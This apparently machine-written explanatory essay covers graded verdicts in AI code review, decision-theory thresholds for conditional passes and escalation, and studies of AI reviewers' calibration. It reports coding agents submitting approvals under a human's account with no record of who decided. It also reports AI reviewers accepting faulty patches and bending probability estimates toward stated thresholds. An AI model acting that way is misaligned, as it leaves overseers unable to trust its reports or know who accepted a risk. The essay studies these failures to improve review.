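# Graded verdicts in AI review, and who may accept the risk of deferred fixes

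## What does a review verdict decide?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the change becomes part of it. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks for repairs, and eventually approves or blocks the change. For decades the reviewer was a colleague, but AI systems now do a large share of the reading. They also review work other than code. For instance, an AI monitor can check the next step of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as running commands or sending messages) before the step takes effect. Every such review has to turn a list of problems into a decision about whether the work may go ahead, and that decision is called the verdict. The simplest verdict is pass or fail. Many reviewers also use an intermediate verdict that lets work proceed while known problems wait for a later repair.

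### From submission to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to accept card payments in its own app. A developer, or a coding agent following the developer's instructions, writes a payment endpoint (an address on the shop's server that receives a card number and an amount from the app and returns "accepted" or "declined"). The code works, but it has no rate limit (a cap on how many requests one caller may send in a given time). Somebody with a list of stolen card numbers could send thousands of tiny payments and learn from the responses which cards still work, and ordinary customers would notice nothing.

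The developer writes the endpoint on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, so that the work doesn't change the main branch, from which the shop builds its live product. To merge the work into the main branch, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before merging. (Engineers at Meta call this a diff.) On the hosting service GitHub, a pull request is a page with the changed lines, a discussion and a merge button. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, list five roles for pull requests: they group changes for testing and merging, give reviewers a place to discuss them, preserve the reasons behind them, record who proposed and who approved them, and let outsiders contribute.

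GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines three decisions that a reviewer can submit after reading a change. "Comment" leaves general feedback without approving or rejecting the change. "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge. "Request changes" flags feedback that the author should address before merging.

A review verdict is only an opinion until an administrator sets up a merge gate on the main branch, which is a set of conditions that a pull request must meet before it can be merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the options. An administrator can require a certain number of approvals from people with write access, or an approval from a code owner, the person or team listed as responsible for the files. If reviews are required, an outstanding request for changes blocks the merge. When the reviewer who made the request is unavailable, anyone with write access can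 dismiss it, unless the administrator has restricted that power. The administrator can also require every comment thread to be resolved, but resolving a thread means only that someone has addressed or acknowledged the comment, so a developer could resolve the thread about the rate limit by promising to fix it next week.

Besides review, a merge can depend on automated checks, such as tests and security scans, that run on the proposed code and return a result. A check can block a merge only if an administrator has made it required. A required check stops the merge if it fails, but lets it through if the result is "success", "neutral" or "skipped". GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job shows up as "Success", so a security scan that never ran can let a merge through just as easily as one that ran and found nothing. By default, none of these restrictions apply to administrators.

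These mechanisms check that a review has been recorded. Reviewers must judge whether the payment endpoint is safe, and GitHub has recently widened the group that can approve a change. Its 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI* had the subtitle "Why developers will always own the merge button". According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by its AI assistant Copilot since 1 September 2026 has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not count towards the merge requirements. If an administrator switches on a further setting, which is off by default, Copilot can submit an approval that does count. Copilot's judgement of the code may be the same in both cases, but it can count towards the merge requirements only when the setting is on.

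The pressure behind this is that AI writes more changes than people can read. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Volunteers face the same pressure. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests for Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that creating one now takes far less effort than reviewing it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering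 software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI review sponsored that survey, so its numbers should be treated with some caution, but a count of actual pull requests also suggests that review is falling behind. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment, and that agents alone had reviewed 59% of the remainder. It is less clear that AI review relieves the pressure. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up.

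### What is wrong, whether to proceed, and who answers for the rest

People often run together three things that happen around the merge button.

A finding is a reviewer's claim that the code has a specific problem, such as "the payment endpoint has no rate limit." Anyone can check it by reading the code.

A verdict is the reviewer's decision on whether the work may proceed. It depends on the circumstances as well as the finding. A missing limit might be harmless on a server that only the shop's own testers can reach, but intolerable on one open to the internet. The report of the missing limit is a blocking finding if the limit has to be in place before the merge, and a deferred finding if the change goes ahead without it.

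One widely available product separates findings from verdicts. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a reviewer that tags each problem as Important (a bug to fix before merging), Nit (minor) or Pre-existing (a bug that was there before the change). Its check always ends as "neutral", however many Important bugs it finds, so it never blocks a merge. A team that wants to block merges can write its own rule using the counts for each tag. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the product's launch in March 2026, described approval as "still a human call". In the shop's case, such a reviewer could report the missing rate limit at the top of the page without blocking the merge.

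The third thing concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the fixes and safeguards actually in place. NIST's *residual risk*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several definitions, one of which refers to risk responses that people have "documented and performed". A ticket to add a rate limit only documents the response. Until somebody writes and deploys the limit, the full risk of card testing remains part of the residual risk, just as if nobody had noticed the problem.

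Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, to proceed with a known residual risk. A reviewer who approves the endpoint without spotting the missing limit has made a mistake rather than accepted a risk, because they didn't know the risk was there. A reviewer who spots it and approves anyway has given a verdict, but a junior engineer or an AI model may have no authority to expose the shop to fraud. Perhaps the head of payments does. Fields with a longer history of dangerous machinery have formal rules about who may accept a risk, while in software the question often never comes up, because the approval on the pull request seems to settle it.

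A GitHub approval does not always show who decided to approve a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, the technical lead, went through the company's records ahead of a security audit. Manji describes a GitHub approval as a record of an account, a revision of the code, a state and a time. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of the decisions behind the agent-submitted approvals and left others to the agents, but neither Manji nor GitHub kept a record of which were which. The percentage comes from a single company with three engineers and probably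 does not carry over to others. But on any team whose agents log in as people, the gate can confirm that a verdict exists while nobody can establish who gave it or whether that person meant to accept a risk.

### Four possible verdicts

A reviewer who has found the missing rate limit can do one of four things.

| Verdict | Does the endpoint go in now? | What happens to the missing rate limit |
|---|---|---|
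| Pass | Yes | Nobody undertakes to do anything about it |
| Conditional pass | Yes | The developer has to add it later |
| Escalation | Not yet | A person or a higher authority decides what to do |
| Fail | No | The developer adds it and submits the change again |

A conditional pass lets work proceed now on the condition that someone fixes named problems later. Escalation hands the decision to a person or a higher authority before the work proceeds. (Strictly, a reviewer who escalates declines to give a verdict, but the practical effect is the same as giving one, because the work stops for the moment.) The two differ in timing and not just in degree of caution, although both lie between pass and fail and suit a reviewer with reservations. After a conditional pass, anyone can send the endpoint unlimited requests from the moment it goes live, and a fraudster who finds it on the first night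 does not have to wait for the repair. Escalation delays the work to get a better judgement. It takes some hours and some of a busy person's attention, but the shop runs no new risk during those hours.

A conditional pass makes sense when the reviewer knows what is wrong and has grounds to think the fix can wait. Escalation makes sense when the reviewer can't tell whether it can wait, or has no right to decide that on the shop's behalf. The two can also be combined. An AI reviewer might escalate the endpoint to the head of payments, who might let it go live for a week with a small group of customers while the developer adds the limit. That would be a conditional pass granted by someone with the authority to accept the risk.

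GitHub has no button for a conditional pass. A reviewer who wants to give one usually clicks "approve" and writes the condition in a comment. The gate then counts the approval and, at most, requires someone to resolve the comment. GitHub supports escalation better. An administrator can require a code owner's approval for the payment files, or leave those files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, so that changes to them always go to a person.

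### Pass with follow-ups

Few teams publish a rule for when a middle verdict is allowed. An exception is soloscrum, a small tool for developers who work alone with coding agents. According to its *Code review process*, findings come from the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit and from a group of AI agents that each look for one kind of problem. Another agent scores the group's findings from 0 to 100, and the tool drops those under 80, because freshly started agents tend to invent requirements. For each remaining finding, the reviewer must choose between fixing it and skipping it for a stated reason.

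The reviewer should fix a finding if it is in scope, meaning that it touches code or behaviour that the pull request introduces or directly modifies, and if the suggestion is correct and the repair stays within a reasonable compass. There are three valid reasons to skip: the finding is out of scope, it rests on a misreading, or it conflicts with a convention of the project. Low severity is explicitly not a reason. An out-of-scope finding also needs a follow-up issue, which is an entry in the project's list of outstanding work. The verdict then comes out as follows:

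- **Pass:** the developer has fixed every finding, or there were none.
- **Pass with follow-ups:** the reviewer has skipped one or more findings as out of scope, and each has its own follow-up issue.
- **Fail:** at least one real violation of correctness, security or the project's definition of done remains unfixed and is not legitimately out of scope.

Under this rule the payment endpoint fails. The missing rate limit is a security problem, and it is in scope because the pull request introduces the endpoint. The endpoint fails even if the developer sincerely promises to add the limit on Monday and there is a follow-up issue for it. Suppose the developer adds the limit, and the reviewer notices that the shop's old login page, which the pull request does not touch, has no rate limit either. That finding is out of scope, so the reviewer opens an issue for it and the change passes with follow-ups.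 The login page has the same defect, and it is arguably worse there, but holding back the payment endpoint would not protect the login page.

This makes soloscrum's middle verdict much stricter than a conditional pass in general. It is meant for problems that existed before the change, and does not allow the change to introduce a security hole. It is looser in another respect, because the rule only requires the agent to confirm, before the change moves on, that follow-up issues recording the problems exist. It does not require a date or an assignee for the repairs.

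A person always does the merge. soloscrum's *PR lifecycle* lets the agent take any step that one command can undo and that leaves no lasting external effects, such as marking a pull request as ready. The agent may not merge, because merging can trigger deployments and notifications that nobody can take back. After either kind of pass, the agent waits for the automated checks (a failed check turns the pass into a fail), displays the merge command and stops. The user then types the command, and does not have to read the follow-up issues first.

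## When is a middle verdict better than pass or fail?

soloscrum's rule sorts findings by kind. The reviewer decides whether a problem is real and in scope, and the verdict follows. But a reviewer is often unsure whether the problem is real. An AI reviewer that reads the payment endpoint sees no rate limit in the new code, yet the shop may run a gateway in front of its servers that already caps requests from any one caller. In that case the finding is a mistake and the endpoint is sound. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, handles this by combining the probability of a fault with the cost of each kind of error.

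### The threshold between pass and fail

Let p be the probability that the endpoint is faulty. A false accept costs C_FA, which here is mostly fraud. A false reject costs C_FR, which is mostly the price of holding up a sound endpoint for no reason. Suppose for now that correct verdicts cost nothing. A pass then has an expected loss of C_FA × p, and a fail has an expected loss of C_FR × (1 − p). The two are equal when

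p = C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

and the reviewer should fail the endpoint once p reaches that value. With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a false accept costs ten times as much as a false reject, it drops to 1/11, or about 0.091, so the reviewer should fail even an endpoint that is 90% likely to be sound.

The consequences of a wrong verdict should affect only the threshold. If the shop's owners become more worried about fraud, a reviewer who put the risk at 20% should change the verdict but keep the estimate, because the code hasn't changed.

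### Adding a conditional pass

A conditional pass costs a fixed amount d for tracking and repairing the problem. The shop also suffers a share k of the harm the fault would have caused if left alone, because thieves may find the endpoint before the developer adds the limit, or the developer may never add it. The expected loss is therefore d + k × C_FA × p.

If the loss from needlessly delaying a sound endpoint is one unit (C_FR = 1), and C_FA = 10, d = 0.2 and k = 0.3, the expected losses are 10p for a pass, 0.2 + 3p for a conditional pass and 1 − p for a fail.

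| Probability of a fault | Pass | Conditional pass | Fail | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.99 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Conditional pass |
| 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Conditional pass |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.70 | Fail |

A conditional pass has a lower expected loss than a pass when the probability p is above about 0.029, where 10p = 0.2 + 3p, and a lower expected loss than a fail when p is below 0.20, where 0.2 + 3p = 1 − p. Between those values it is the best of the three verdicts. Its advantage is largest at p = 1/11, where pass and fail each have an expected loss of 0.91 and a conditional pass has one of 0.47.

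All of this depends heavily on k. At k = 0.5 the middle band shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.13, and at k = 0.7 to between 0.067 and 0.10. At k = 0.78 it closes. The last place where a conditional pass can win is p = 1/11, because the better of pass and fail is at its most expensive there. Its loss at that point is 0.2 + 10k/11, against 10/11 for the others, and the first number is smaller only if k is below 0.78. For any costs, the condition is

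k < 1 − d × (C_FA + C_FR) / (C_FA × C_FR)

and when k is higher than this, a conditional pass is never the best verdict, whatever the probability of a fault.

k has two causes, harm that comes before a repair and repairs that never happen. Suppose that a tenth of the harm comes before even a prompt repair, and that developers never make a fraction u of the promised repairs. Then k = 0.1 + 0.9u. The value of 0.3 in the example corresponds to developers forgetting about 22% of repairs, and the band closes when they forget about 76%. Much of the benefit is lost well before then. If developers forget half, the most a conditional pass can save falls from 0.44 units to 0.21. Whether this verdict is worth using therefore depends on how many deferred fixes teams actually make, which they have to measure.

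A reviewer who misjudges k can do worse than one who never defers a fix. Suppose a reviewer believes k is 0.3, sees a fault probability of 0.15 and gives a conditional pass, with an expected loss of 0.65. If k is really 0.9, the expected loss is 1.55, compared with 0.85 for a fail and 1.50 for an outright pass. The outright pass does slightly better than the conditional pass because it avoids the loss from tracking a repair that is rarely made.

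Some harms also happen too fast for a later fix to prevent them. If the endpoint exposed stored card numbers, a thief could copy them all on the first night. Then k would be close to 1 however diligent the developer was, and a promise to fix the code later would not justify letting the endpoint go live.

### When the reviewer is sure of the fault

In the example so far, the reviewer is unsure whether the code has a bug, but many conditional passes cover problems that everyone agrees are real. With the costs above, such a pass would never be right, because failing faulty work costs nothing. But in practice, a delay costs the shop sales even when the code has a bug.

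A fault that is certain to exist can still merit a conditional pass if its harm is modest compared with the loss from waiting. If the delay counts as a loss of one unit in either case, a pass loses the full harm H, a conditional pass loses 0.2 + 0.3H, and a fail loses 1. The conditional pass has the smallest loss when H is between about 0.29 and 2.7. Below that range the fault is too trivial to be worth tracking, and above it the harm justifies the delay. The missing rate limit, with a harm of 10, still fails. A change with a confusing error message that loses the shop a few sales might reasonably go ahead with a follow-up.

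### Paying not to decide

Escalation has a different drawback, because the endpoint stays offline while someone else looks at it. The basic rule for when to escalate comes from research on machines that recognise written characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for declining to classify an input, and related the share of inputs that a system declines to the share that it gets wrong. Engineers call this the reject option, but it corresponds to escalation in code review, where rejecting work means failing it.

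In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated the rule for choosing between two classes. The system picks the more probable class, but declines to decide if that class's probability is below a threshold set by the relative losses from an error and from declining. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of 0.2, a reviewer should ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2, which is when the probability of a fault is between 0.2 and 0.8. Asking is never worthwhile if its loss exceeds 0.5, because a coin toss would have an average loss of only 0.5.

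When the errors have different costs, the same idea still works. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets it out in general form: find the answer with the lowest expected loss, and decline to decide if that loss is higher than the price of declining. Suppose that it costs 0.5 units to ask the shop's head of payments, counting the delay and the time spent, and that the head of payments always gets it right. If the only alternatives are pass and fail, the reviewer should escalate for any p between 0.05 and 0.5. If a conditional pass is also available, the cheapest choice changes three times as suspicion grows:

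- **Pass** when p is below about 0.029.
- **Conditional pass** from there up to 0.1.
- **Escalation** between 0.1 and 0.5.
- **Fail** above 0.5.

With these losses, a conditional pass suits work that is probably sound, and escalation suits work the reviewer seriously doubts. If escalating carries a loss of 0.8 or more, it is never the best verdict.

People also make mistakes on the cases escalated to them. If the head of payments misses one fault in ten, the expected loss from escalating is 0.5 + p instead of a flat 0.5, and the range of p in which escalation is best shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.25. An unreliable repair adds the same kind of term to the loss, because in both cases the shop takes a fixed loss and still suffers part of the harm.

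Hellman and Raviv's paper also gives a useful upper bound on the workload from escalated cases. Each escalated case has at least a certain chance of error, so a system can escalate many cases only if it would have a high error rate when deciding every case itself. A reviewer that would be wrong 5% of the time if it decided everything, and that escalates whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%, will escalate at most a quarter of its cases. If an AI reviewer whose probabilities are correct escalates more than that, it either would be wrong more often than its owners think or is using a lower threshold.

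### Two thresholds instead of one

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao described a general form of the middle verdict in *Three-Way Decision* (2009). Yao was working on rough sets, a method for describing a category when the available facts cannot fully separate its members from everything else. Some objects clearly belong, some clearly don't, and the rest fall in a boundary region. Yao proposed accepting the first group, rejecting the second, and holding off or investigating further on the third.

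Yao's method assigns a loss to each of three decisions, both when the object belongs to a category and when it doesn't, then compares expected losses to get two probability thresholds. For the payment endpoint, let the category be "sound code". If the code is sound, the losses for pass, conditional pass and fail are 0, 0.2 and 1. If it is faulty, they are 10, 3.2 and 0. (The 3.2 is the fixed loss of 0.2 plus three tenths of the harm.) Under Yao's formulas, the reviewer should pass the code when the probability of soundness is at least 0.971 and fail it when the probability is 0.80 or less. These are the earlier thresholds of 0.029 and 0.20, restated as probabilities that the code is sound rather than faulty. Yao also gives a condition for the upper threshold to exceed the lower one, and with these losses it again requires k to be below 0.78.

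The mathematics applies equally to a conditional pass and an escalation, because the table records only the loss from each decision. Yao mainly had in mind a delayed decision, which is closer to escalation. The simplified formulas assume that the middle decision causes at least as much loss as rejection when an object is outside the category. That assumption excludes the confusing error message, where everyone knows about the fault and a delay would do more harm than living with it for a while. In such cases a reviewer has to compare the three losses directly.

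Yao says that people often pick the two thresholds by intuition, although they would usually find it easier to state the costs, especially in money. This seems right for code review. Few people could say whether a payment endpoint should need a 97% or a 99% chance of being sound, but a shop can estimate how much it would lose from a night of card-testing fraud and from a week's delay.

### Can an AI reviewer supply the probability?

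These rules assume that the reviewer knows the true probability of a fault, but every AI reviewer estimates it from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and undecided cases when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also warns against using the rule when a system has estimated its confidence from data.

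*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortcut of telling an AI reviewer how harmful its errors would be and letting it choose the verdict. The study used 360 reported issues in Python projects. For each issue, an AI agent had written two patches (proposed code changes), one that passed the project's automated tests and one that failed. Four AI reviewers read the 720 patches without running them: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool. They gave 15,792 responses across all the experiments.

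In the main comparison, each reviewer saw the same patch under two policies and had to give a failure probability and a verdict. One prompt treated the two errors as equally bad. The other treated a false accept as ten times as bad and included the matching failure-probability threshold of about 0.091. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, including a card marked "warning" or "clear" from a separate AI monitor, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

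The reported probability should also have stayed the same under both policies, but it changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. DeepSeek, the most consistent reviewer, gave exactly the same probability under both policies for only 31% of patches, and the others did so for about one in ten.

Some of that movement is noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues measured this noise by repeating 40 prompts per reviewer. After they subtracted it, the policy accounted for about 4 to 7 points with Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek the remainder was 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. The headline figures therefore overstate how much the policy changes the estimate. But the full movement matters to anyone who wants to act on a single answer, whatever its cause. The middle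 band in the worked example runs from 0.029 to 0.20, so a shift of about 17 points can move a patch from one side of it to the other.

In a smaller set of carefully balanced comparisons, three of the four models lowered their average estimate of the risk when told that mistakes would have serious consequences, although one might expect them to become more cautious. Grok's average barely changed. Mistral often gave the threshold itself as its estimate. When the monitor's card was "clear", it gave the exact printed figure in 37 of 80 cases, but never in the matching cases where that figure was absent from the prompt. Kudum and colleagues couldn't tell whether Mistral was copying the number, shifting its estimate towards it, or choosing a verdict first and then finding a probability to fit.

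### Worse than rejecting everything

The verdicts were also poor. Kudum and colleagues totaled the penalties for the two patches in each issue, with 10 for accepting the faulty patch and 1 for rejecting the sound one. Rejecting both would always give a total loss of 1. All four reviewers did worse than that when the prompt stated the 10:1 ratio of penalties.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own verdict at 10:1 | Code applies the 10:1 rule to the estimate from the 10:1 prompt | Code applies the 10:1 rule to the estimate from the equal-cost prompt |
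|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

A loss of 3.74 means that GPT-5.5 accepted between 27% and 37% of the faulty patches, at a penalty where it should have accepted almost none. Its verdicts followed the stated rule, given its own reported probabilities, on 97% of patches, and Grok's did on 98%. The errors came mostly from the probabilities. The last two columns of the table use the same threshold and differ only in the prompt that produced the estimates. The estimates from the equal-cost prompt lead to much smaller losses for three reviewers and a somewhat smaller loss for Grok.

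*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a different failure. Ten models were given exam questions that they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong one carried a penalty of up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, by the same arithmetic as in the code-review example. The models hardly ever declined, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

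Wang and colleagues report that stated confidence stayed roughly flat as penalties rose, but a flat average can hide large changes in individual answers, as Grok's results show. Their finding may therefore not contradict Kudum and colleagues' estimates. The models may have behaved differently in the two studies because Kudum and colleagues printed the threshold in the prompt, so a reviewer only had to compare two numbers, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out what a penalty implied. Either way, a team can't assume that an AI reviewer will choose well just because its instructions state the penalties.

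### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

Both papers point to the same remedy of getting a probability from the model and using ordinary code to choose the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that this improved the average score of all ten models on the hardest set of questions when penalties were high. Even then, every model scored below the zero it could have earned by declining every question.

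Kudum and colleagues built a fuller version. The reviewer sees the patch and gives only a probability of failure, without knowing the costs or that anyone will use the number to decide. A statistical model, fitted on separate projects, corrects that estimate and combines it with the monitor's score. A few lines of code then compare the result with the threshold. If the shop's costs change, someone changes one number in the code, and the old risk estimates still mean the same thing.

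Another of their tests supported doing the combining in code. The reviewers received a warning or an all-clear with its stated reliability. If the signal is right 80% of the time, a warning should multiply the odds of a fault by four, and an all-clear should divide them by four. In 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability, applying that calculation in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to revise its estimate.

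When the two kinds of error were weighted equally, the full system accepted between 57.5% and 67.5% of patches, depending on the reviewer. Its loss ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, which is better than rejecting everything. On average, its loss was also 0.07 per issue lower than that of the corrected reviewer estimates without the monitor. At a 10:1 weighting, it accepted no patches, so its loss was exactly 1, the same as rejecting everything by default. It did avoid the heavily penalized mistakes that the single-prompt reviewers made.

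The estimates were too weak to support an approval, given the penalty for a wrong approval. Kudum and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better. Since half the patches were faulty, a forecaster who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. After correction, DeepSeek and Mistral did almost no better, at 0.250 and 0.249. Grok scored 0.242, the monitor 0.233 and GPT-5.5 0.222. For three of the reviewers, the monitor alone was at least as accurate as the reviewer and monitor combined, so most of the combined estimate's accuracy came from the monitor.

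### What a 50% failure rate restricts

The benchmark contains one sound and one faulty patch for every issue. Each patch serves as its own comparison, so the benchmark is well suited to testing whether the policy changes a reviewer's estimate. It is a poor guide to how many changes a team could safely approve, because exactly half its patches fail by design.

The proportion of patches that are faulty can greatly change how much evidence a reviewer needs to pass one. Suppose passing a faulty patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, so the odds of a fault must be below 1 to 10 before the reviewer passes a patch. If half of all patches are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the evidence must be more than ten times as likely to come from a sound patch as from a faulty one. If only a tenth of a team's pull requests are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 9, and evidence that favours soundness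 by slightly more than 1.1 to 1 is enough. At a failure rate of 5%, the reviewer should pass a change unless something counts against it. The same AI reviewer could therefore approve nothing on the benchmark and most changes at a company with careful developers. Rejecting everything would also look far worse at that company, because nearly every rejection would hold up sound work.

Kudum and colleagues say that their comparison with rejecting everything does not transfer directly to real projects. They tested only accepting and rejecting, so their results don't show how a conditional pass would have performed. They counted a patch as faulty only if it failed the project's tests, which may be a poor measure of security. An endpoint without a rate limit could pass every test if none of them sent thousands of requests. A team that wants to set its thresholds this way would need to fit the system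 to its own pull requests and count the faults that its tests miss.

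## How many grades can an AI reviewer tell apart?

A team that lets code choose the verdict still has to decide what kind of answer its AI reviewer should give. The reviewer could answer yes or no, pick one of three labels, rate severity from 1 to 5 or give a score out of 100. A finer scale can carry more information, but only if the reviewer uses it consistently. If the reviewer rates the missing rate limit 3 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, a rule that treats those ratings differently will give the same code different verdicts.

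### Four tests of a scale

Repeat agreement is the easiest to measure, by giving the reviewer the same work again and counting how often the grade stays the same. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) did this with yes/no criteria for medical and scientific answers, collecting three separate verdicts on each. Any two verdicts matched about 95% of the time, but that average includes many easy cases. On criteria that some answers met and others didn't, agreement fell to between 86% and 91%.

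A reviewer can also make the same mistake every time, so a team should compare its grades with those of experts. The percentage of grades that match can be misleading. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a criterion that 93% of answers met, so a judge could score 93% on it by always answering "met". Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared the model Llama 3.1 70B with people on 100 code review comments, kappa was 0.88 for the type of comment but 0.64 for its clarity.

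If the reviewer gives probabilities, a team can check their calibration, meaning whether cases rated at 80% turn out that way about 80% of the time. But if a tenth of a team's changes are faulty, a reviewer that answers "10%" for every change is perfectly calibrated without helping the team tell faulty changes from sound ones, a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. Poorly calibrated estimates can still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled nine (10%). However, a randomly chosen conjecture that it settled had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than one that it didn't. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.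 A team could correct such estimates against past results, because their order is informative even though the numbers are far too high.

The last test is whether adjacent grades differ in outcome. The same model settled 2 of the 42 conjectures that it rated between 50% and 59%, and 1 of the 19 that it rated between 60% and 69%. Both rates are about 5%, so the two bands amounted to one grade. In a similar example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge estimated the probability that the first answer was better in each of 490 pairs.

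| Judge's average estimate in the band | How often the first answer was better |
|---|---|
| 17% | 12% |
| 29% | 41% |
| 43% | 53% |
| 69% | 46% |
| 88% | 76% |

The judge's top and bottom bands are informative, but the middle three are not in the right order, so the five bands were worth about three grades: probably worse, hard to say, and probably better. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts a similar result from 2024, when researchers compared GPT-4's scores out of ten with human scores and could separate only three groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. There is no reason to think three is a fixed limit for language models, but a ten-point scale doesn't guarantee ten distinguishable grades.

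### Two, five or a hundred grades

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, tested the choice of scale directly. Three AI judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, using instructions that differed only in the scale. The researchers measured how much of each scale the judges used by calculating how often two random answers received the same score. If that happens one time in seven, the judge is using the equivalent of seven equally used grades. They also checked how often the answer a judge scored highest for a prompt also received GPT-4's highest score for that prompt, using GPT-4's scores as the reference.

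| Scale | Effective number of grades | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Judge's favourite matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The hundred-point scale did best here, although the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values, mostly multiples of five. This result supports long scales in code review less than it appears to, because the judges were compared against another AI model's opinion and had to pick the best of about four answers, where every tie forces a random choice. A reviewer deciding whether the payment endpoint may merge doesn't have to rank it against three other endpoints. And when Gondara and colleagues trained models on the answers selected under each format, they could not detect a consistent difference between the formats.

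In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, on a measure where 1 means identical, was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. However, the raters could use fractions on all three scales, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study compares ranges of numbers more than numbers of grades. The kind of task also affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.582 for judging the quality of summaries.

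Changing a scale's range can change individual scores substantially. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted the results to scores out of 100. They found that 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale. Such shifts were more common on tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, than on those with checkable answers (19.9% against 11.8%). Unusual ranges such as 0.74 to 1.48 caused some of the largest shifts, but the ordinary 0–100 scale also moved 24% of the scores for following instructions by more than 10 points. A team that has set a merge threshold on one scale should therefore measure the threshold again before switching to another.

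*SLR-Eval* (2026) is probably the most relevant comparison for anyone considering a third verdict. It collected nine AI judgements on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs, in tasks about designing software specifications. Two judgements agreed 94.1% of the time when the judges could say only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and 92.3% when they also had to separate responses that contradicted a criterion from those that merely failed to meet it. Chance-corrected agreement fell only from 0.836 to 0.819. So a third grade need not reduce consistency much if it has a clear meaning.

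### A checklist or a short scale?

"Partly satisfied" is harder to define than "contradicted". In *Autorubric*, the criterion with the worst agreement between the judge and the human grader was about partial explanations. Its kappa was −0.385, worse than chance, because the judge tended to give credit where the human grader had not. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of grading answers to medical questions, merged a five-point scale into three points because grades such as "partially agree" mostly added variability.

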